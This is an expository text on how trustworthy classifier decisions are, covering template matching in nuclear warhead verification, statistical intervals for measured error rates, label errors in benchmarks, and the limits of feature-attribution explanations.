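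Even the refusal rate depends on how much the designers allow for differences between genuine items. If the 17 channels vary independently and every σᵢ is right, χ²ᵣ exceeds 4 for about one genuine warhead in 20 million. If genuine warheads vary twice as much as the designers assumed, TRIS would refuse about 45% of them. Seager and colleagues give no measured error rates. Tewell says in *Template Measurement Approach* (2014) that learning what tolerance is achievable would require a large population of like and unlike items. In an American demonstration he describes, radiation clearly distinguished different types of weapon, but telling apart individual weapons of the same type was very difficult.

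Weapons that contain uranium rather than plutonium often emit gamma rays too weak for a useful template, so some systems stimulate the material with an outside radiation source. Yan and Glaser mention a blind test in which one such system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. The test is good evidence that real types differ, but none of the items was designed to imitate another. Sandia has kept to gamma-ray templates, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) present a third version of its system in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

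### The Princeton design

Researchers at Princeton University have developed a template system in public, so that anyone can examine the method. They had in mind a fake with plutonium missing from its centre, which is hard to detect because plutonium strongly absorbs its own gamma rays. Only about 7% of those at 600 keV, a typical energy, get through one centimetre of it, so the detector receives radiation mainly from the outer layer. In *Virtual Gamma-ray Spectrometry for Template-Matching Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Schirm and Glaser simulated hollowing out a solid plutonium ball with a radius of 3.8 centimetres in steps. Comparing spectra revealed the change only when the remaining shell was thinner than 4 to 5 millimetres, by which point about two thirds of the plutonium was gone.

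The intended feature was a complete warhead component, but the template had mostly captured the component's surface. A template can thus contain a shortcut that did not come from training. The designers could find this one by calculation because they knew exactly what the detector compared.

Göttsche, Schirm and Glaser (2016) responded in *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* by requiring an item to match its template in three ways:

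- The shape of the spectrum must agree, which tests the mixture of isotopes.
- The total count rate must agree, since it depends on the surface area facing the detector.
- The gamma rays from a sheet of polyethylene in front of the detector must agree. Neutrons escape from deep inside the item, hydrogen in the sheet captures them, and each capture releases a gamma ray of 2.223 MeV. The number of these rises with the mass of fissile material.

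In their simulations, the combination distinguished a valid plutonium item from various invalid ones. Uranium emits few neutrons by itself, so Glaser and Göttsche (2016), in a conference paper on the same design, suggest adding a neutron source.

The Princeton group compares the shapes of two spectra with a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each spectrum, the device computes the fraction of counts at or below each energy. The distance D is the largest gap between the two fractions at any energy. Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2016), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, tried this on a prototype whose parts cost about $700. A cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead. They simulated the fake by placing a weak caesium source beside the cobalt, which added about 7% to the count rate. They took 50 one-minute measurements of each.

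D was 0.004 ± 0.003 for the valid item and 0.016 ± 0.003 for the invalid one, and Kütt and colleagues call the identification reliable at a threshold of 0.010. That threshold is only twice the quoted spread from either average. If the spreads are standard deviations and D is roughly Gaussian, the test would reject the valid item about 2% of the time and accept the invalid one equally often, and 50 measurements are too few to establish a much lower rate. Random scatter in 175,000 counts should give D a spread of only about 0.001. The rest presumably comes from the equipment, such as small shifts in its energy calibration, so a threshold calculated from counting statistics alone would have been too strict.

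A later prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that a hidden switch is implausible because the processor has only about 4,200 transistors and predates any plan to use it for inspections. The program sums (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ over 12 energy channels. Random scatter alone would give a total of about 12. Kütt and Glaser measured a valid and an invalid item 150 times each, again with cobalt and caesium, and the two groups of measurements were clearly distinct. They set the threshold arbitrarily at 100, but write that the parties to a real treaty would have to negotiate it, taking into account manufacturing tolerances, the age of the weapons and both error rates.

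### Trusting the reference item

All these error rates are relative to the template. If the host supplies a fake as the reference item, the device will accept identical fakes and reject genuine warheads, and its measured accuracy will still be excellent. Yan and Glaser call this the most fundamental challenge of the approach. They suggest picking the reference at random from warheads on deployed missiles, on the assumption that a state would not arm its missiles with fakes.

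Inspectors must also be sure that nobody has altered the template since then. TRIS signs the stored file cryptographically, which reveals any change but prevents inspectors from learning anything about the contents. Glaser and colleagues propose storing the template on punched cards instead. The host could lay a mask over a card to reveal selected numbers, such as the total count in one channel, and keep the others secret.

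### A network with a template built in

A 2023 proposal replaces the fixed comparison formula with a Siamese neural network, which has two branches with identical weights. One branch receives the measurement of the reference warhead, and the other receives that of the inspected item. Each branch reduces its measurement from about 5.4 million numbers to a list of 720. A final layer takes the absolute difference between the two lists, entry by entry, and turns it into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The developers argue that a network built this way does not need to memorise the spectrum of any particular warhead.

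They trained and tested it on simulated measurements. The full network was right in 93.8% of comparisons based on a model of a Soviet warhead. A smaller version works on encrypted data, so whoever runs it never sees the spectrum. This version accepted no fakes in its test but rejected 22.5% of the genuine items.

Some properties follow from the architecture, so we can establish them without experiments. Swapping the two measurements can't change the score. Two identical measurements always produce a difference of zero, and therefore the same score whatever the warhead. But very different measurements can also get that score, because they can produce the same 720 numbers. Even when the numbers differ, differences in separate entries can cancel in the final layer if its weights have opposite signs.

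Anyone who knows the template and the variances can use the TRIS formula to work out exactly which spectra would pass. Training determines which differences count for the Siamese network, and no formula gives the distribution of its scores for genuine items, so its developers can set the threshold only by trial. They acknowledge that a host with access to the network could use a genuine warhead to design spectra that the network misclassifies, but expect that no physical object could produce most of these spectra.

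## How precisely an error rate can be measured

The Siamese network's threshold, like that of almost any trained classifier, could be set only by trial. To measure a classifier's error rate, testers have to run it on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. They don't need to understand how it works, and they can use probability theory to calculate how precisely the count estimates the error rate.

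### From a count to an interval

Suppose a tester draws n negative cases independently from the population where the classifier will run. If p is the unknown false-positive rate, each case produces a false alarm with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin. The number of false alarms then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k false alarms) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of n. The same formula covers missed positives.

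The tester has to estimate the true error rate, p, from the number of errors on the test set, k. In 1934 C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson proposed an interval containing every value of p that is consistent with k. The lower end of their 95% interval is the p at which k or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the p at which k or fewer would. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of test sets give an interval that contains it.

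In the hospital example, the lung-edge network found 140 of 200 collapsed lungs, which gives an interval of 63% to 76% for its detection rate. Among the 20 patients without a drain, it would find about 14, and the interval would widen to 46% to 88%. The drain network finds none of the 20, so its interval is 0 to 17%. Twenty cases are enough to show that the drain network fails on these patients, but far too few to measure the lung-edge network's detection rate precisely.

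Many papers use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation. If a test finds no errors, this interval has zero width, as if the classifier were certain to be perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred cases, and notes that the Clopper–Pearson interval is often wider than necessary. In comparisons on small test sets, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals gave the best balance of width and reliability for yes-or-no results. Neither has the Clopper–Pearson guarantee for every value of p, and that guarantee seems worth some extra width when the result supports a safety claim.

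Other measures of performance need their own intervals. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested common methods of calculating these intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending mainly on the measure and how the researchers averaged it.

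### No errors in n trials

If a test produces no false alarms, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas the two-sided interval above would end at about 3.7/n. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 negatives without any false alarms. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number as 2,995.

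A good classifier can easily fail this test. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, half of what the tester wants to rule out. The chance of no false alarms in 2,995 negatives is still only 22%. A larger test can allow a few errors and is fairer to the classifier:

| False alarms allowed | Negatives needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
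| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |

The tester has to choose a row before testing. If the tester adds cases after a failed first test and tries the second, a bad classifier gets two chances to pass by luck, and the risk of wrongly passing it rises above 5%.

### Fixing the threshold first

The binomial model assumes that p is fixed before the tester draws any cases, and choosing the threshold from the test results breaks that assumption. If a classifier's scores are pure noise and the test set has 20 positives and 20 negatives, its true accuracy is 50% at any threshold. But the threshold that works best on those 40 cases will get about 59% of them right on average.

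Choosing among several networks has the same effect. If a team tries 20 networks that each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one produces no false alarms on 2,995 negatives. Designers can calculate a matched filter's threshold from the noise, but for a trained classifier they need one batch of labelled cases to set the threshold and another to count the errors.

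A threshold set from data can guarantee a limit on the false-alarm probability. Mandap and colleagues study programs that screen for AI-written text, where a false alarm means flagging a human author. They rank a new document's score against the scores of m human-written documents. If the new document is also human-written and comes from the same population, every rank is equally likely, so the probability that it scores above all the others is at most 1/(m + 1). With 999 human-written documents, flagging a new document only if it scores above all of them therefore keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 0.1%.

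Here 999 documents are enough, a third of the 2,995 negatives in the test above, because the guarantee is weaker. The 0.1% is an average over all the batches of 999 documents that might have been used to set the threshold, and about 37% of those batches give a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 0.1%. A separate test measures the false-positive rate of the threshold actually in use.

The number of documents required also grows if the program tests each document several times. Mandap and colleagues consider three detectors that each run on four lengths of text. Dividing the permitted 0.1% error rate equally among the twelve combinations raises the requirement from 999 documents to 11,999.

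### Several samples from one source

In these formulas, n is the number of independent cases. Suppose a test uses 3,000 texts, ten from each of 300 authors, and the classifier tends to flag either everything an author writes or nothing. The test then amounts to 300 trials, and finding no false alarms shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

Usually the dependence is weaker. If each source supplies m samples, and the errors on two samples from the same source have correlation ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

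n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten texts per author and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 texts give about as much precision as 800 independent ones. The same applies to several X-rays of one patient or many frames from one video. Testers who don't know the correlation can avoid overstating the precision by counting sources instead of samples. If some of the patients also appear in the training data, the measured error rate will be too low, and adjusting n won't fix it.

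### Base rates

Whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is low enough depends on the prevalence. Suppose one case in 1,000 is positive, and a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million cases, it flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 999 of the 999,000 negatives, so 53% of its 1,899 flags are false.

A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even if the classifier found all 1,000 positives, half of its flags would still be false. To make 90% of flags correct at the original detection rate, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.01%. To show that they had succeeded, they would have to test the classifier on about 30,000 negatives without a false positive.

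*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample. Because violations are rare, the team tunes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, subject to a minimum detection rate. False positives also raise the estimate far more than missed violations lower it, so the team treats a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the cases that affect the estimate most.

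### Correcting a count of flags

If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the prevalence from the share of cases that it flags. Let θ be the prevalence, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

share flagged = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

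In the example, the classifier flags 0.19% of cases. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%.

The formula subtracts f from the share flagged. When positives are rare, these two values are nearly equal, so a small error in f changes the corrected prevalence a lot. Suppose the testers estimated f from 3,000 negatives, of which the classifier flagged three. The Clopper–Pearson interval for f runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Putting those two values into the formula gives a prevalence range from below zero to 0.19%. Even with 30 flags among 30,000 negatives, the corrected prevalence could range from 0.05% to 0.14%.

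The correction also assumes that r and f are the same in the new population as in the test. Dobi and colleagues point out that errors may be more common on widely viewed or risky content, so they check the language model on cases drawn the same way as the daily sample. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but as a rule of thumb they apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

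### Prediction-powered inference

Often labels are the main expense. A doctor can check a few hundred X-rays, while a machine can label a million, with some errors. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The analyst averages the machine's labels over all N cases, and then corrects that average using n randomly chosen cases that the doctor has also labelled:

estimate = average machine label (N cases) + average of (true label − machine label) (n cases)

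If the machine labels too many cases positive, the second average is negative by the same amount, apart from chance, and cancels the bias. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the machine is. Its variance is

σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the machine's labels and σ_ε² is the variance of the differences between true and machine labels. With a very large N only the second term matters. The same method can estimate a prevalence, an accuracy or any other average.

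A refined version multiplies the machine's labels by a weight λ, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) calculates that this version reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between true and machine labels. With an R² of 0.5, the analyst needs about half as many trusted labels.

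Under their formulas, the share of labels saved also depends heavily on prevalence. A machine with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% saves 82% of the labels if half of all cases are positive, but only 43% if one case in 1,000 is positive. Estimating the lower prevalence to within half its value would take about 15,400 trusted labels without the machine and about 8,800 with it. At this prevalence, the unrefined method would do slightly worse than ignoring the machine, because the machine is wrong on 1.1 cases in 1,000, so the corrections vary more than the true labels do.

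Prediction-powered inference is generally more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its variance is smaller in large samples when both methods use the same randomly chosen trusted labels. One practical advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the error rates can come from a study where positives were more common, provided that r and f carry over.

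The intervals for prediction-powered estimates usually rest on a normal approximation, which is poor for rare events. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, a random sample contains only five or six frauds on average. The 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 92.1% of the time, both for ordinary prediction-powered inference and for random sampling without model predictions.

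Three newer methods use the classifier's predictions to select which transactions to label, favoring those with uncertain predictions. Their intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes caused much of this. The classifier gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods seldom selected them. A sample with none of these frauds makes both the estimate and its apparent spread too small, so the interval is too low and too narrow. On seven other data sets, where positives were more common, the intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. For something as rare as fraud, a plain random sample with a Clopper–Pearson interval is less efficient but safer.

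### How many rare events are enough

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, ask when there are enough data to settle the decisions about particular kinds of patient, a stricter question than how often a classifier errs. In one simulation, 2% of patients have a disease, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, estimates each patient's risk from five measurements. Doctors refer patients whose risk is at least 10%. Foo and Chang certify the model once its confidence intervals are narrow enough and lie clearly above or below 10% for at least nine tenths of the patients who might need referral.

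All four ways of fitting the model gave similar weights after only about ten cases of the disease. But none of the 1,000 simulated runs reached certification by 8,000 patients, because certification depends on the number of sick patients, and only about 160 of the 8,000 were sick. At 64,000 patients, about 1,283 of them sick, 99.3% to 99.4% of runs had reached it.

Results on real records were similar. Foo and Chang fitted the model to 300,000 American births, including 1,660 infants who died within a year. On births from the following year, its AUC was a respectable 0.85, but the intervals did not settle the decision for 41% of the infants who might have needed follow-up. The AUC could be good despite this because the great majority of infants were clearly at low risk.

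They also measured how much checking results repeatedly increases the chance of a wrong conclusion. For 40 kinds of patient whose risk was exactly 10%, ordinary 95% intervals wrongly placed at least one kind above or below 10% in 19% of runs. When the analyst looked 20 times as data came in, that figure rose to 76%. Wider intervals that allowed for every planned look kept the figure at 0.5% or less.

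This kind of certification depends on having the right model. When the true risk included a curved relationship that the regression left out, every certified run contained at least one wrong decision, typically one in 60. The binomial interval doesn't require a correct model of the risk, because it depends only on how the testers drew the cases. However, it gives only an overall error rate and doesn't show whether any individual decision is correct.

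Counting is impractical for the rarest failures, because showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion inputs would take three billion inputs without one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using small language models and treating the choice of one particular word fragment as the failure. The method breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to estimate from a moderate sample. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, each with a one in ten chance of occurring given the stage before.

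These methods use the network's internal activations instead of treating the classifier as a black box, and their results depend on a model fitted to how those activations vary. Older methods that search for inputs that trigger the failure often find none and estimate the error rate as zero. Another existing method tends to overestimate the rate, which may be preferable when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

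### When the answer key is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the labels being correct. Suppose one in 1,000 examples labeled negative is really positive, and a classifier flags 90% of these mislabeled examples. Its measured false-positive rate will be 0.09% even if it never flags a true negative. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires labels with far fewer errors than one in 1,000.

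Popular test sets can be much worse than that. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and forms. Researchers commonly use it to compare document classifiers. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%, with a 95% interval of about 98.7% to 98.9% on its 40,000 test pages.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit in which seven volunteers spent about two years looking at every page. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the categories, most of the rest belonged in a different one, and a small share fitted more than one. Among pages labelled as letters, 31% had a wrong label, and most of those that belonged in another category were memos. The original collection did not define its categories,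 so the auditors wrote their own definitions, and some borderline cases are open to dispute. The reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was substantial but not complete.

Even so, the best model's error rate of 1.2% is about a ninth of the error rate in the labels. If the test pages are typical, the model must agree with a wrong or doubtful label on at least 9% of them. This is easier because, as Larson and Leach found, at least 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. They also found that 92% of all pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits, and that a classifier given only features of these codes reaches 69% accuracy. The codes also make agreement easier because they reflect a page's place in the archive, which correlates with its label even when the label is wrong.

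Automatic checks are a poor substitute for this sort of audit because they flag labels that disagree with a trained model, and a model trained on systematic errors learns to reproduce them.

After correcting the labels, removing the codes and leaving out test pages with duplicates, Larson and Leach retrained 13 models. The models' accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and the best, LayoutLMv3, went from 94.8% to 96.5%. The original test set had barely shown how much harm the wrong labels did. On 1,002 pages from other sources, correcting the training labels alone raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy from 83.7% to 97.2%.

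### Conditions that nobody sampled

Even with perfect labels and thousands of independent cases, the interval applies only to data drawn the same way as the test set. Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 negatives, but 1% of the negatives it later processes come from a new scanner that was not represented in the test set. If it flags all of those, its false-positive rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the test's upper bound of 0.1%. Rare conditions can also be missing by chance. A condition that affects one case in 3,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random test set of 3,000 cases.

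Some researchers nevertheless think that testing is the best foundation available. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including at other sites, instead of explanations of individual decisions, because current explanation methods can't show whether a given decision is sound. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that many clinicians care more about proven accuracy than about how a system reaches its output, and that some experiments suggest explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, explanations produced after training are often unstable and may not match what the network computes.

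The comparison of patients with and without chest drains supports this side, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not need to explain the network to make it.

*The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* takes the opposite view, that performance figures alone cannot assure reliability and that explanations let people question how a model decides. This general argument doesn't address the concern that explanations may be unreliable. A stronger argument is that a test covers only the conditions somebody sampled, and a team that knows what its network responds to can work out which conditions to add, as in the hospital example. However, a plausible but wrong explanation could lead the team to test the wrong conditions.

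## What feature attribution computes and where it misleads

Developers often start with feature attribution to learn what a trained network responds to. It scores each part of an input by its importance to the network's output. For an X-ray, the scores form a heat map over the image. Several commonly used formulas define importance differently, so they can give different scores for the same network and X-ray.

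### Five scores for one function

Suppose a network responds both to chest drains and to the edge of a collapsed lung, and computes

f(d, e) = min(1, d + e)

Here, d is how clearly a drain shows and e is how clearly the lung's edge shows, each from 0 to 1. In one X-ray, d = 1 and e = 0.8, which add up to 1.8, so the output is at its maximum of 1.

The gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which the output changes when feature j changes very slightly. Since the output is well above the cap, a slight change in d or e has no effect, so both gradients are 0.

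Ablation replaces one feature with a neutral value, here 0, and measures how far the output falls. Removing the drain lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, and removing the lung's edge leaves it at 1. Ablating one feature at a time gives low scores to features that can substitute for each other.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

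(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The baseline represents an input without the features, and for images it is often all black. If d and e both start at 0, the output rises until α = 5/9, where d + e reaches 1, and then stays flat. The drain scores 1 × 5/9 = 0.56 and the edge scores 0.8 × 5/9 = 0.44. The two scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. With a baseline of d = 0.5 and e = 0, the drain scores 0.19 and the edge 0.31, so the edge now scores higher.

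Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The analyst adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

φⱼ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {j}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of features, R runs over the orders, S_R contains the features that come before j in order R, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. If the drain comes first, it contributes 1 and the edge contributes 0. If the edge comes first, it contributes 0.8 and the drain contributes 0.2. The averages are 0.6 for the drain and 0.4 for the edge. The analyst has to decide how to represent absent features. This calculation sets them to 0, whereas SHAP, the best-known version, fills them in with values from other examples.

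Permutation importance, the shuffling method described earlier for random forests, scores a feature over a whole data set. Suppose half the X-rays are like this one, the other half come from healthy patients with d = e = 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Shuffling the drain values gives half the healthy patients a drain. The network wrongly flags them, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling the edge values lowers accuracy by the same amount.

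| Method | Drain | Lung edge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0.20 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Shapley value, absent features set to 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Permutation | 25 points | 25 points |

All of these calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline and similar choices with every heat map.

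### Suppressor variables

A feature can get a high score even if it has nothing to do with the label. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier receives two measurements:

x₁ = y + noise  
x₂ = the same noise

The noise is independent of the label, so x₂ alone does not help predict it. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so the best rule subtracts x₂ from x₁ and is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

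The gradients are 1 for x₁, which contains the label plus noise, and −1 for x₂, which contains only the noise, so the two look equally important. If x₂ recorded the noise at half strength, the best rule would be x₁ − 2x₂, and x₂ would have twice the weight of x₁ despite being useless on its own. Scores for single cases can be even more misleading. If the label is +1 and the noise is −2, then x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of +2, so x₂ appears to be the evidence for the label and x₁ appears to count against it, even though only x₁ contains the label.

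*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) warns brain researchers about this problem. A region with a large weight in a model of brain activity may be unrelated to the mental process under study. For linear models, the paper's remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for x₁ (the variance of the label) and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single predictions of nonlinear models by fitting a linear model near the input and correcting its weights.

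Methods other than gradients have this problem too. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the scores of many methods for a more general case where the noise in the two measurements is correlated but not identical. The best weight on x₂, relative to that on x₁, is −c s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. Integrated gradients, permutation, the usual Shapley values and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input) all gave x₂ a nonzero score whenever c was not zero. The few methods that gave it zero all used the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

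Suppressors also occur in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees a high attribution score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

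Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) extend this into a criticism of explainable AI as a field. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they argue that researchers invent algorithms without ever defining what a correct explanation would be, so whatever an algorithm highlights counts as important by definition. A common test of an explanation is to remove the highlighted features and see whether accuracy falls. An explanation that highlights x₂ passes, because removing x₂ lowers accuracy.

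Haufe and colleagues propose that developers first establish what the user needs to know, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method. As one necessary condition for many uses, they suggest that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They also point out that simple models can lead to this mistake too. The rule x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be, so following Rudin's advice to use interpretable models would not prevent it.

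### What the model uses and what is related to the label

The disagreement is partly about two different questions: whether the model's output depends on a feature, and whether the feature is related to the label. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Related to the label | Unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses it | Intended feature or shortcut | Suppressor, such as x₂ |
| Model does not use it | The drain, for the lung-edge network | Irrelevant feature |

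Defenders of attribution reply that it is meant to describe the model, not the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this case for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Shapley values have two main versions. The interventional version fills in an absent feature while ignoring the features that are present. For a linear model, the score is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the weight times the feature's difference from its average, so an unused feature always scores zero. The observational version fills in values that usually occur with the features that are present.

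Chen and colleagues used records of 25,535 Americans to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version of the attribution method assigned importance to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with the measurements the model did receive.

They recommend choosing the version to suit the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional scores set the order. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational scores found more of the 40. But Wilming and colleagues found that the observational version also assigns importance to suppressors, so it does not reliably measure a feature's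 relation to the label.

The defenders are right that changing x₂ changes the output of x₁ − x₂, and anyone auditing the model should want to know that. The criticism by Haufe and colleagues then applies to people who draw conclusions about the disease from a description of the model. But the defenders' reply assumes that the scores describe the model correctly, and a theorem shows that we can't rely on this assumption for complicated networks.

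### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the network's output would respond if that feature changed within some range around its present value. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
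- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

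SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. When a method has these properties, any rule that uses a feature's score to distinguish between any two behaviours, such as the output rising or falling with the feature, does no better than guessing in the worst case. The rule's worst-case detection rate is no higher than its worst-case false-positive rate.

The proof is simplest for a network f that depends on one feature. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0 and its present value is 1. Completeness then fixes the score as f(1) − f(0), whatever f does between those values. Three networks could all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present value, even if the first is rising near the present value, the second is flat and the third is falling. The feature's score is 1 in all three. Linearity extends this to networks with more inputs, because the proof can use models that ignore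 all but one of them.

A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the network ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

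The theorem limits the conclusions people can draw from the scores of methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Both methods meet the requirements of completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they describe it as proving that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, such as the mortality model above. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution might work better on the networks that people actually train.

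Their experiments give little support to that hope. They trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost all of them. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so results could differ for something as large as a drain.

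Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature many times and running the network each time. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the tester wants to detect a 1% change in the output when the feature varies by up to 5%. For one feature, their formula gives a detection rate of 92% with five random trials, and no false positives. For ten pixels that vary together, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials, and the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

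### Provable explanations

Another kind of explanation comes with a proof that a set of features is sufficient. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their present values guarantees the same label, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. In the first example, with a threshold of 0.5 and features that can take any value from 0 to 1, the drain alone is sufficient because when d = 1, the output is 1 for every e.

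Researchers establish this for a real network with a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in the range changes the label or finds one that does. Most networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative (off) and pass it on unchanged when it is positive (on). Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. The verifier therefore calculates upper and lower bounds on every unit's input. Many units are always on or always off within the range, and the verifier checks both cases for the rest.

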